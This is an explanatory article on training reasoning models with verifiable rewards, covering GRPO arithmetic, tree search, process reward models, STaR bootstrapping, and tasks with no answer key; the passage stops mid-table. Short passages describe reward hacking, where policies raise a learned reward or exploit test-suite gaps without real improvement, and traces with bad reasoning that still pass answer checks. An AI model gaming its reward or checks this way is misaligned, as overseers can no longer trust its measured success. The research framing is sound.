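# Verifiable training signals for reasoning models, and what happens on tasks without ground-truth answers

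## What is a verifiable training signal?

A verifiable training signal is a score that a fixed procedure gives to a language model's output after checking it against something trusted, such as a known answer, a set of software tests or the rules of a formal logic. Developers use these scores to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like that in the successful ones. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming. However, it requires a way to mark the attempts, and much of what people ask of chatbots, such as advice, essays and stories, has no answer key or test to check against.

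### Traces, answers and two ways to train

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce quite different text, and the training method depends on that variation.

A reasoning model responds to a question with a trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, followed by the answer itself. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, write this pattern as question, reasoning steps, answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of that name, the Chinese company DeepSeek describes prompting the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, so that a program can find the answer.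 A rollout is one complete attempt, including both trace and answer. The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs.

Supervised fine-tuning changes a policy by imitation. Someone supplies a prompt with a good response, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of that response becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For reasoning, the good responses have to include worked traces, and Ke and colleagues call human-written ones prohibitively expensive to collect. DeepSeek had a second complaint, that imitating human solutions caps a model at the quality of those solutions. (The examples need not come from people. STaR, a method from 2022, fine-tunes a model on those of its own traces that reach the right answer.)

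In reinforcement learning, the policy generates rollouts, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Nobody has to write a good response, as long as someone or something can recognise one. But a right-or-wrong mark carries much less information than a worked solution, which provides a target for every token. The mark provides one bit for a whole rollout, and rollouts in DeepSeek's runs could reach 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, calls this feedback weak but scalable, and lists as an open problem when it is enough and when training needs something richer.

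### Verifiers, reward models and judges

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects an output. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a pre-trained model into an assistant. *Tulu 3* gives a response a reward of 10 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The training objective subtracts a penalty from this reward that grows as the model's output distribution drifts from its starting distribution.

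In answer matching, the simplest kind of verifier, a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with an answer key. *Tulu 3* used this method for 7,473 grade-school word problems and 7,500 competition problems. When it evaluated models on the competition problems, a more forgiving routine that looked for the answer in three different ways sometimes raised the reported score by up to 10 points. The models had solved those problems but written the answers in the wrong format, so a verifier as strict as the original routine would withhold reward from some correct answers.

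For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The tests don't need a reference program, and many differently written programs can pass.

A formal proof checker works on proofs in a language such as Lean, where every statement and inference has an exact syntax. It confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule, and it rejects any proof with a gap.

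These checks differ in how much they verify. Answer matching checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer through two cancelling mistakes earns full reward. Unit tests check code only on the inputs they include. A proof checker verifies the whole argument, but someone must first translate the problem into the formal language, and the checker cannot determine whether that translation is faithful. Narrower checks test only whether a response follows instructions about its form. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts in *Tulu 3* included such instructions, each with its own function to test compliance.

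Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead gets its reward from a reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a neural network, the reward model, on many such choices to output a single number that is higher for responses people would prefer. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this works in any domain where someone can pick the better response. But the reward is a learned guess, so it may track length or formatting instead of quality.

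DeepSeek used both kinds of reward. For general requests, it trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model supplied the preferences by judging each pair four times in randomised order, so human judgement entered only indirectly. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used no neural reward models because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large runs, where the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. For the same reason, even the last stage of training used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. *Tulu 3* reports a similar but milder result. On grade-school problems, adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward gave noisier and worse results than using the verifiable reward alone.

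An AI judge is an existing language model that developers prompt to compare two responses, or to grade one on a scale, instead of training a scorer. The prompt can include a trusted answer, a rubric (a weighted list of criteria), or both. Wolfe lists the known biases of judges, which include favouring longer responses, the response that comes first in the prompt, and their own outputs, as well as grading badly on problems they cannot themselves solve.

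The term "verifier" is used loosely, and an NVIDIA developer guide applies it to reward models, AI judges and even human labels. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, draws a sensible line between preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge, and RLVR, which trains against a program. This narrower sense is worth keeping because the two kinds of signal fail differently. Someone can read a faulty program and find the error, but a learned score can go wrong in ways that aren't written down anywhere. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) goes further and describes exact correctness rewards as "not directly manipulable by the policy". That seems fair when the reward checks a number against an answer key, but a policy can exploit gaps in a test suite.

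### One update, worked through

The usual algorithm for updating a model from these ones and zeros is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that uses less memory. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well the policy can be expected to do. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each rollout with the policy's other attempts at the same question.

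For example, a model might generate eight rollouts for one question (a common group size, though DeepSeek used 16). If two are correct, the verifier gives those two a reward r of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

- The mean reward is μ = 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards disagree, is σ = √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433.
- Each rollout's advantage is A = (r − μ)/σ. For the two correct rollouts that is 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and for the six wrong ones −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

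Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in the two correct rollouts, with weight 1.73, and lowers it for each token in the six wrong ones, with weight 0.58. A clip limits how much the change in any token's probability can count in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. This assigns credit coarsely, because a pointless detour in a correct rollout gets the same push as the step that solved the problem. The difference between them emerges only when updates are averaged over many rollouts.

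Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how large the push is. Leave the clip and the penalty aside, and write s for the direction in parameter space that makes a given rollout more probable. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update for that question is

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G,

where s̄₊ is the average direction over the correct rollouts and s̄₋ the average over the wrong ones. So the update points from the wrong attempts towards the right ones, and σ scales its length. For groups of eight the arithmetic comes out like this:

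| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows matter most. If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The model learns from a question only when its rollouts include both a success to move towards and a failure to move away from. When all eight fail, a near miss gets the same reward as gibberish.

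Such unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question the policy solves 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are unanimous and therefore useless for training, as are 44% of groups of sixteen. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, samples more questions than it needs and discards those with unanimous groups until the batch is full. In its experiments, this reached the same performance faster.

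Discarding groups in which every answer gets the same reward keeps them from taking up space in the batch, but it doesn't help the model learn from questions it always fails. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model must sometimes produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it, so NVIDIA advises developers to choose tasks where the model succeeds sometimes but not reliably.

The division by σ is the contested part of the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that it inflates the advantages on questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. Without the division, the update has length σ² instead of σ, so the update for a group with one success in eight is 44% as long as that for an evenly split group, rather than 66%. Whether the extra weight on these questions is a bias or a benefit depends on how much one wants the policy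 to work on its hardest problems.

### DeepSeek-R1 and after

OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model kept improving with more reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* published one in January 2025 and became the public demonstration of the method. DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, from a base model without supervised fine-tuning or worked traces. It ran GRPO for 10,400 steps with two rewards, one for a correct final answer or passing code and one for using the right format. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer across the model's samples raised it to 86.7%. However, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces and was poor at writing and open-domain questions. The released R1 was also trained with supervised fine-tuning and reward models,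 so it is weaker evidence for what a verifier can do alone.

By 2026, RLVR is ordinary practice. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026), a paper on reward design, calls it the dominant paradigm for reinforcement learning on language models. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on about 1.2 million rollouts, using 37 datasets and 21 verifiers, though some of the verifiers may fit only the company's broad sense of the term. On a much smaller scale, Verma did all his runs on one or a few GPUs.

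### Which tasks have something to check

R1-Zero learned from problems with known answers. Examples of such problems include competition mathematics with an answer key and programming exercises with tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies directly to these tasks.

Other tasks have a correct answer that nobody knows. For example, a conjecture may have an undiscovered proof, and an open question in biology may have a definite answer. Answer matching doesn't work on these tasks because there is no answer key, but some answers can still be checked. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a theorem that no human has proved, and a test suite will accept a program that no human has written. The biology question has neither an answer key nor an easy check, so someone may have to run an experiment.

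Other tasks have no single right answer. A request for a story about a lighthouse keeper has countless good responses and even more bad ones, and readers disagree about which are which. No amount of research would produce an answer key. This differs from a task that allows many correct outputs, such as writing a sorting function, where the code can vary widely but we can still determine whether each version sorts the list.

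*Soft-SVeRL* describes reference answers as "unavailable or insufficient", which comes closer to separating two kinds of task than the usual label "non-verifiable". A reference answer is unavailable for an unproved theorem and insufficient for a story. Writers on the subject tend to group all tasks without known answers together; Wolfe, for instance, gives both creative writing and scientific reasoning as examples of non-verifiable tasks. The distinction affects how any substitute for a verifier can be checked. A substitute signal for the theorem can be wrong, and a later proof can expose the error. For the story, the only test is how well the signal tracks readers' judgement, so the result depends on which readers are chosen.

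Much real use falls outside the known-answer tasks, although the measurements are rough. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 500 English, non-toxic queries from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model label them. It found that 75% had more than one valid answer: 288 had several but countably many, and 89 had infinitely many. The lighthouse story belongs in the last group, about 18% of the sample. The model also labeled more than 75% of all the queries as underspecified, so many of the 288 may have several answers only because the user left something out. WildChat is not a fair sample of chatbot use, either. *How2Everything* (2026) classified queries from a later version of it and found the mix systematically skewed relative to ChatGPT's own traffic.

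*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classifies conversations by topic, not by number of valid answers. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. That figure overstates the open-ended share because many information requests have a right answer. Computer programming, the everyday use where unit tests apply most directly, was a relatively small part of the total.

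## Why do reasoning traces and search trees need an answer that can be checked?

Datasets of problems with known answers often record only the answers. Collections of mathematics problems sometimes include a tidy solution, but seldom the thinking that led to it. Developers therefore have few examples of good reasoning for training a model. They usually have the model write its own reasoning traces instead, and use the known answers to decide which traces it should learn from.

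### What textbooks leave out

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrate the gap with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one of a finite set of points until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The task is to prove that the starting line can be chosen so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes a few sentences. It starts with a line that has about half the points on each side and shows that, as the line turns, it must eventually coincide with the halving line through each other point.

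Only a handful of more than 600 contestants found this. Most tried convex hulls or graph theory and made no progress, while those who succeeded first experimented a lot with the geometry. The published proof contains none of that. It opens with a choice of line that makes sense only to someone who already knows how the proof ends.

Xiang and colleagues write the real process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a),

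where q is the question, the z's are unrecorded thoughts, the s's are the steps of the written solution and a is the answer. Their name for the chain of z's is Meta Chain-of-Thought. On their account, a model trained on questions and polished solutions learns to write the solution but not to find it. Their evidence for this is circumstantial. On a benchmark of competition problems, most models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. OpenAI's o1 models were the exception, and their lead generally grew with difficulty. That fits the theory, but o1 differed from the other models in more than the length of its traces.

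If no one has recorded the reasoning traces, the model has to generate candidates by sampling, and training needs a way to separate the good ones from the bad. STaR and related methods do this by checking each candidate's final answer, which requires no labels on the reasoning itself.

### A search tree, worked through

Marking a whole trace as right or wrong loses information, because the mark doesn't show where a failed trace went wrong. A search tree recovers some of that information. Its root is the question, each intermediate node is a partial solution, and each leaf is a finished attempt.

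Suppose the question asks for the sum of all whole numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 2,418.

1. **Expand.** The model samples several possible first steps. One plan is to add the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 and subtract the multiples of 15, which would otherwise count twice. Another is to list the qualifying numbers and add them one at a time. A careless plan adds the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 and stops there.
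2. **Complete.** The model writes eight full solutions from each first step.
3. **Check the leaves.** A program compares all 24 final answers with 2,418. Subtracting the overlap gives 6 correct answers out of 8. Listing gives 2, because adding 47 numbers leaves plenty of room for slips. The careless plan gives 0, since all eight completions arrive at 2,733.
4. **Pass the result back.** Each first step receives the share of correct answers beneath it, so the values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

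The search then repeats these operations deeper in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search, the standard family of algorithms, usually chooses the next node by adding a bonus for less-visited branches to each node's average reward and taking the highest total. The bonus is λ√(ln N_parent / N), where N counts visits to the node, N_parent counts visits to its parent and λ sets how much to explore. With λ = 1, the three first steps score 1.38, 0.88 and 0.63, so the next samples go to the plan that subtracts the overlap. That plan's bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate, and the search eventually tries listing again.

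A value in this tree depends on both the step and the model completing the solution. A stronger model might notice the double counting halfway through and recover, which would give the careless plan a positive value. Eight completions are also a small sample. If the model succeeds from a given step 20% of the time, all eight completions will still fail about 17% of the time.

### The same tree without the check

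If nobody knows that the answer is 2,418, the model can still expand and complete, but the program has nothing to compare the leaves with. The program could instead use the model's own confidence in each answer. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to the answers that subtract the overlap, 0.5 to those from listing, and 0.9 to 2,733, which comes from short, clean arithmetic every time. When the program passes these ratings back up the tree, the first steps get values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9.

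The worst plan now ranks first, so the search will draw more of its samples from it, and training on the result will make the mistake more common. The values are just averages of the model's ratings of its own work. Averaging over many leaves smooths out random noise in those ratings, but it can't remove an error that all of them share.

I made up those ratings, so to speak, for the example, but confident mistakes are real.

 

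*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds tree search to RLVR. When every leaf in a tree fails the check, it trains the model against the wrong path the model was most confident in, measured by the lowest average entropy, or spread, of its next-token probabilities. This averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.09% for a randomly chosen wrong path and 61.90% for the least confident one. The differences are small, but they suggest that confident errors were the most useful to train against. A system that used confidence as its reward, with no answer key, would reinforce those same paths.

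A proof checker can score the leaves of a search tree as well as an answer key can, and in chess and Go, where tree search became well known, the rules determine who won. When the leaves are drafts of the lighthouse story, the only available score is somebody's judgement.

### Labels for single steps

The counts from a tree can also train a second model, called a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Training a process reward model requires a label for every step, and human labels are expensive. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) instead infers the labels from known final answers, counting a step as correct if some branch below it reaches the correct answer. By this rule, the careless plan counts as wrong, while subtracting the overlap and listing both count as correct, so the labels don't record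 the difference between 0.75 and 0.25.

Their value for a partial solution also measures progress. Write r_k = 0 if step k is correct and 1 if it is wrong, and m_k for the number of steps still needed. Then

v_k = max(v_{k−1} + w_k, 0), with w_k = (1 − v_{k−1})(1 − 2r_k)/(m_k + 1) and v₀ = 0.

For a solution with three correct steps, the value rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. If the second step is wrong, two steps are still needed, so w₂ = −2/9 and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

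The method alternates between training a policy and a process reward model. The process reward model learns to predict v and guides the tree search. String matching, or in some cases a language model, then compares the finished answers with the known ones. The method fine-tunes the policy on the correct traces, trains the process reward model on values from the tree, and repeats the cycle. Zhang and colleagues started with about 473,000 partial solutions to science problems. For examples of wrong steps, they used steps written by a weak model and assumed they were wrong.

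They ran two rounds on three small models. The averages below cover MATH (competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and CEval-Hard (Chinese exam questions).

| Model | Average at start | Average after two rounds | MATH at start | MATH after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 24.78 | 29.02 | 20.76 | 34.28 |
| Mistral-7B: MetaMATH | 22.33 | 26.50 | 29.34 | 24.40 |
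| SciGLM-6B | 33.63 | 35.90 | 25.18 | 23.90 |

All three models' average scores rose, but two of the models scored lower on MATH after training, even though the training questions were mainly mathematics. The LLaMA model also scored 28.99 without this training when its prompt included a few worked examples, so some of its gain may have come from learning how to respond to the test.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that filters whole traces by checking the final answer against an answer key, and another, Self-Rewarding, in which the model judges its own answers. After two rounds, Self-Rewarding had the higher average on all three models, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. The benchmarks are so small that one point is only a few questions, and two rounds may be too few for errors in self-judgement to build up. Still, the experiment doesn't show that an answer key beats self-judgement when the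 traces come from ordinary sampling.

The evidence for the process reward model is better. On the MATH test set, using the later version to select answers gave 48.5% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for taking the most common answer with the same token budget. It did this without seeing the answers to the test problems, which is much of the appeal of such models. But it learned to score steps from problems with known answers, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown that the method works on tasks without ground truth, such as dialogue.

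### Trees inside reinforcement learning

A process reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes and starts to write steps unlike those the reward model learned from. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does not use one. At each update, it builds new trees with the current policy, checks the answers at the leaves and calculates the value of every step from the share of correct answers beneath it.

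They score a step by adding two differences: its value minus the root's value, and its value minus its parent's value. In the worked example, the root's value is 8/24, or 0.33. Suppose the eight completions that subtract the overlap split evenly at the next step. Four use a formula for each sum, and all are correct. The other four add the multiples by hand, and two are correct.

| Step | Value | Minus root | Minus parent | Score |
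|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the overlap | 0.75 | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
| List the numbers | 0.25 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Add and stop there | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Subtract the overlap, then use the formula | 1.00 | +0.67 | +0.25 | +0.92 |
| Subtract the overlap, then add by hand | 0.50 | +0.17 | −0.25 | −0.08 |

Adding by hand succeeds more often than the average attempt but less often than the average continuation from the same good start, so its score is slightly negative. GRPO on whole rollouts would reward every step of the two lucky completions, including the hand addition. Hou and colleagues also divide each step's score by the square root of the number of leaves below it, because a shared step appears in many rollouts and would otherwise count too heavily.

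To save tokens, the search starts from complete responses and branches at the tokens where the model was most uncertain, often words like "but", "since" and "wait". This yields 30 responses per question using roughly as many tokens as 16 independent ones. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 36.0% on six mathematics and coding benchmarks before this training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its average to 41.6%, and the tree version raised it to 44.5%.

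Crediting individual steps probably accounts for less of that gain than you would expect from the design. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 responses, the average fell to about 41.3%, no better than ordinary sampling. Much of the benefit seems to come from getting more checked answers for the same number of tokens. Generation was about half as fast, because current software isn't built for branching.

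DeepSearch passes results back differently. A correct leaf gets +1 and an incorrect one −1, steps nearer the leaf receive more of that score, and a step that has led to a correct answer keeps its positive score even if later branches fail. Wu and colleagues applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 3,000 steps of RLVR. Fifty more steps with DeepSearch raised the model's average from 61.70% to 62.95% in 330 GPU hours, whereas 1,875 more steps of ordinary training took 1,883 GPU hours and reached 62.02%. A plain version of the same tree search, however, lowered the average to 60.27%. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) continues this line of research by applying tree search to policy-gradient learning from limited samples.

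### Search histories as training text

In all these methods, a program outside the model runs the search. Another approach is to write the search out as text, including the wrong turns, and train a model to produce all of it. That text would include some of the thinking that textbooks omit.

The usual test is Countdown, a game in which you combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is unused, and combining it with the 10 gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. It goes back again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and finishes with 5 + 5 = 10. The training text includes all of these moves.

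Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, generated 500,000 such histories with 12 simple search strategies and trained a 250-million-parameter model on them from scratch. Only about 57% of the histories reached the target. The researchers trained a second model on the best solution path for all 500,000 problems, with no dead ends. The first model solved 51.27% of new problems and the second solved 25.73%, even though the first model's training data contained far fewer correct solutions.

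Although 43% of the training examples were failures, the training still depended on a check, which is written into the search histories. After each dead end, a line states that the result and the target are unequal, and only then does the search turn back. If those lines were missing or wrong, the model would have no way to learn when to abandon a branch and when to stop. In Countdown the check is a comparison of two numbers, which the model can learn to do itself.

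Later work relies more openly on known solutions. Gandhi and colleagues improved their model by fine-tuning it on 100,000 of its own correct histories, and separately by reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness and penalised length. The improved models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) inserts a subgoal into a history, deletes what follows and has the model resume the search from there, which helps only if the subgoal lies on a path to a solution. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on full search histories and on solutions alone in Countdown and Sudoku. After GRPO, the backtracking model differed in its number of mistakes from the histories it had imitated, a sign that training with checked rewards had taught it to do more than copy them.

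### Verification against imitation

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) analyze theoretically whether a model learns better by copying good search histories or by having its own attempts marked. One learner receives n correct traces from an expert, and the other receives correctness marks on n of the base model's own attempts. Each may write up to H tokens on a new problem. The reward is 0 per token until the model reaches the correct solution and 1 per token afterwards, so a model scores higher the earlier it solves the problem.

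The result requires a base model that is heterogeneous, meaning that its correct traces for one problem vary widely in length, and anti-concentrated, meaning that a fair share of its attempts do noticeably better than its own average. Under these conditions, imitation falls short of the best nearby expert by at least the order of H/√n in the worst case, while a simple method based on verification falls short by at most the order of H/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if H and n are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 tokens' worth of reward for imitation and 1 for the verification method.

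A model trained to imitate correct solutions has to copy both the quick ones and the rambling ones, because nothing indicates which are better. A model that receives scores on its own attempts can find out which did well and concentrate on those.

The test on real mathematics problems is less direct than the theorem. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on traces that joined several wrong solutions to a correct one, then compared them with a system that sampled many answers and used a trained verifier to pick the best. The verifier system used test-time tokens about eight times as efficiently and training data about six times as efficiently, but it didn't use reinforcement learning, which required too much compute at this scale. On a toy task, reinforcement learning also beat imitation, although its performance fell at the largest token budgets as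 the learned verifier became less accurate.

Imitation was 2.1 points ahead on the problems whose solutions varied least, where the theory predicts it might win, and 4.7 points behind on those whose solutions varied most.

The imitation methods labeled "verifier-free" still depend on a check. By definition, the expert's traces all reach the correct answer, and in the experiments Setlur and colleagues obtained them by sampling until one did. The imitation learner uses the check once, to filter its data, while the other learner uses it to score both good and bad attempts. The theorem is therefore about how best to use a check, and it tells us little about training without one.

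### Students that never see an answer key

The best practical argument against needing a checkable answer is distillation, in which a smaller model imitates a stronger one. The smaller model can evidently learn a lot about reasoning without anyone checking its own attempts. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averages 29.10%, and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averages 49.46%. Hou and colleagues started one of their runs from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model that already averaged 63.6%, far above the 44.5% that their tree method got from a model twice the size.

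But R1 wrote the traces, and R1 had learned from answer keys and software tests, so the student benefited from checking done during its teacher's training. Setlur and colleagues also compared s1, a model distilled from the traces of Google's Gemini Thinking, with their own system, which uses a verifier to select among many short answers. They found that the verifier system did better for the same number of tokens.

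Training a student model on its own attempts, graded by a verifier, can improve it further. This reinforcement learning raised the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 49.46% to 61.70%, using about 24,000 GPU hours. The 7-billion-parameter student gained only about two points, which Hou and colleagues attribute to training problems that were probably too easy for it.

Distillation also needs a teacher that is already good at the task. For competition mathematics, the teacher's skill originally comes from training with a program that compared answers. For general requests, R1 was trained with a reward model that DeepSeek had trained on another language model's preferences, so a student that copies R1's stories inherits those preferences.

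## How is training data built up from problems with known answers?

A model that can already reason a little can also improve without a stronger teacher. It attempts problems with known answers, trains on its own traces that reach those answers, and then attempts the problems again. Researchers call this loop bootstrapping, and explanations of it usually start with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner).

### STaR, step by step

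*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds training data in rounds. It starts with a pre-trained model, thousands of questions that have answers but no reasoning, and a handful of questions with worked reasoning.

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a trace and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the trace if they match.
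3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and the model tries again. If the new trace reaches the correct answer, the program keeps the trace and deletes the hint, so the training text reads as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
4. Fine-tuning on all the kept traces produces a new model.
5. The new model begins the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

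One example question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a mouth, a fruit basket and a grocery cart. Once the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, the model only has to find a reason for that answer, such as that a cart holds groceries before you pay. Without such hints, questions that the model always fails would add no traces to the training data, and the model would stop improving once it had learned what it could from the others.

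The program never checks the reasoning. STaR assumes that traces with correct answers are better, on the whole, than traces with wrong ones.

### The objective

STaR looks like a recipe for collecting data, but Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates reinforcement learning. Write x for a question, y for its known answer, and r̂ and ŷ for the trace and answer the model samples. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of correct answers,

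J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, is

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)].

The last factor is the direction that makes the sampled text more probable, and supervised fine-tuning follows the same direction. A wrong answer has a reward of 0, which multiplies this factor by zero. Discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the successes is therefore a policy gradient method with a reward of 0 or 1. Unlike this method, GRPO also learns from the failures.

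STaR only approximates the exact gradient. It uses the model's most likely trace instead of a random one, which reduces noise but explores less, and it makes many updates on the same batch of traces. Hints are a larger departure. When the model is given the answer as a hint, its traces come from p(r | x, y), the distribution of traces given the problem and the answer, and it may almost never write such traces without the hint.

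The gradient also weights each problem by the probability p that the model solves it, since the problem's term equals p times the average direction over its correct traces. All else being equal, a problem the model solves half the time counts five times as much as one it solves a tenth of the time.

### Results and failures

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA, their main test, has five-choice questions about everyday life.

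| Method | Accuracy (%) | Training questions used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | about 0 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 100 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0 | 100 |

GPT-3 is about 30 times as large, so the result was good evidence that training on reasoning helps. The STaR figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several rounds.

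STaR reached 89.5% accuracy on adding numbers with up to five digits after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. Without hints, the model had to do well on sums of one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints and to 10.7% with them. Hints added only 0.5% of the training questions there, so they could hardly have made much difference.

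GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic because it solved too few problems to generate useful data. On questions with two options, many poor traces pass the filter because a guess is right half the time. Even with five options, some accepted traces just restated the question, saying that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the hints with more random sampling, the model reached more correct answers through bad reasoning, and its working on arithmetic eventually became meaningless.

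Newer models don't always gain much from STaR. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on competition mathematics in *EPICAR*. Accuracy rose from 45.86% to 49.52% for Qwen-3-8B, fell from 41.44% to 38.16% for Qwen-3-1.7B, and barely changed for three Llama-3 models.

### From STaR to current pipelines

Many later versions drop the hints, sample more traces per problem and keep the correct ones. This is rejection sampling, a statistical term for drawing samples from a distribution and discarding those that fail a condition. The surviving traces follow the model's own distribution, restricted to correct answers. ReST-EM, a 2024 method, is formulated in terms of expectation-maximisation, an older statistical procedure that alternates between filling in missing data, here the traces, and refitting a model. ReST-EM also limits how many traces each problem can contribute.

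STaR fine-tunes the original pre-trained model in every round to avoid overfitting, and ReST-EM does the same. Other methods continue from the latest model. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, compared the two approaches and found that continuing raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% over all their experiments, with 16.4% less computation. Continuing therefore looks like the better default, although much of the gain comes from one dataset. In their main experiments, it raised accuracy on CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, from 53.4% to 94.2%, while the average gain on the other five datasets was about 2 points.

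Today's pipelines combine filtered fine-tuning with RLVR. According to Koh and colleagues, Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used STaR to enlarge its fine-tuning set. Both Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 include a STaR stage to deal with traces that are too long, hard to read or in mixed languages. Reinforcement learning rewards such a trace if its answer is correct, but developers collecting a dataset can discard it for being unreadable.

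### Where the accepted traces come from

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts each of 1,000 problems four times. Its chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 50% for 400 of them, 10% for another 400, and zero for the remaining 200.

| Problems | Solve rate | Attempts | Expected correct traces | Problems with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
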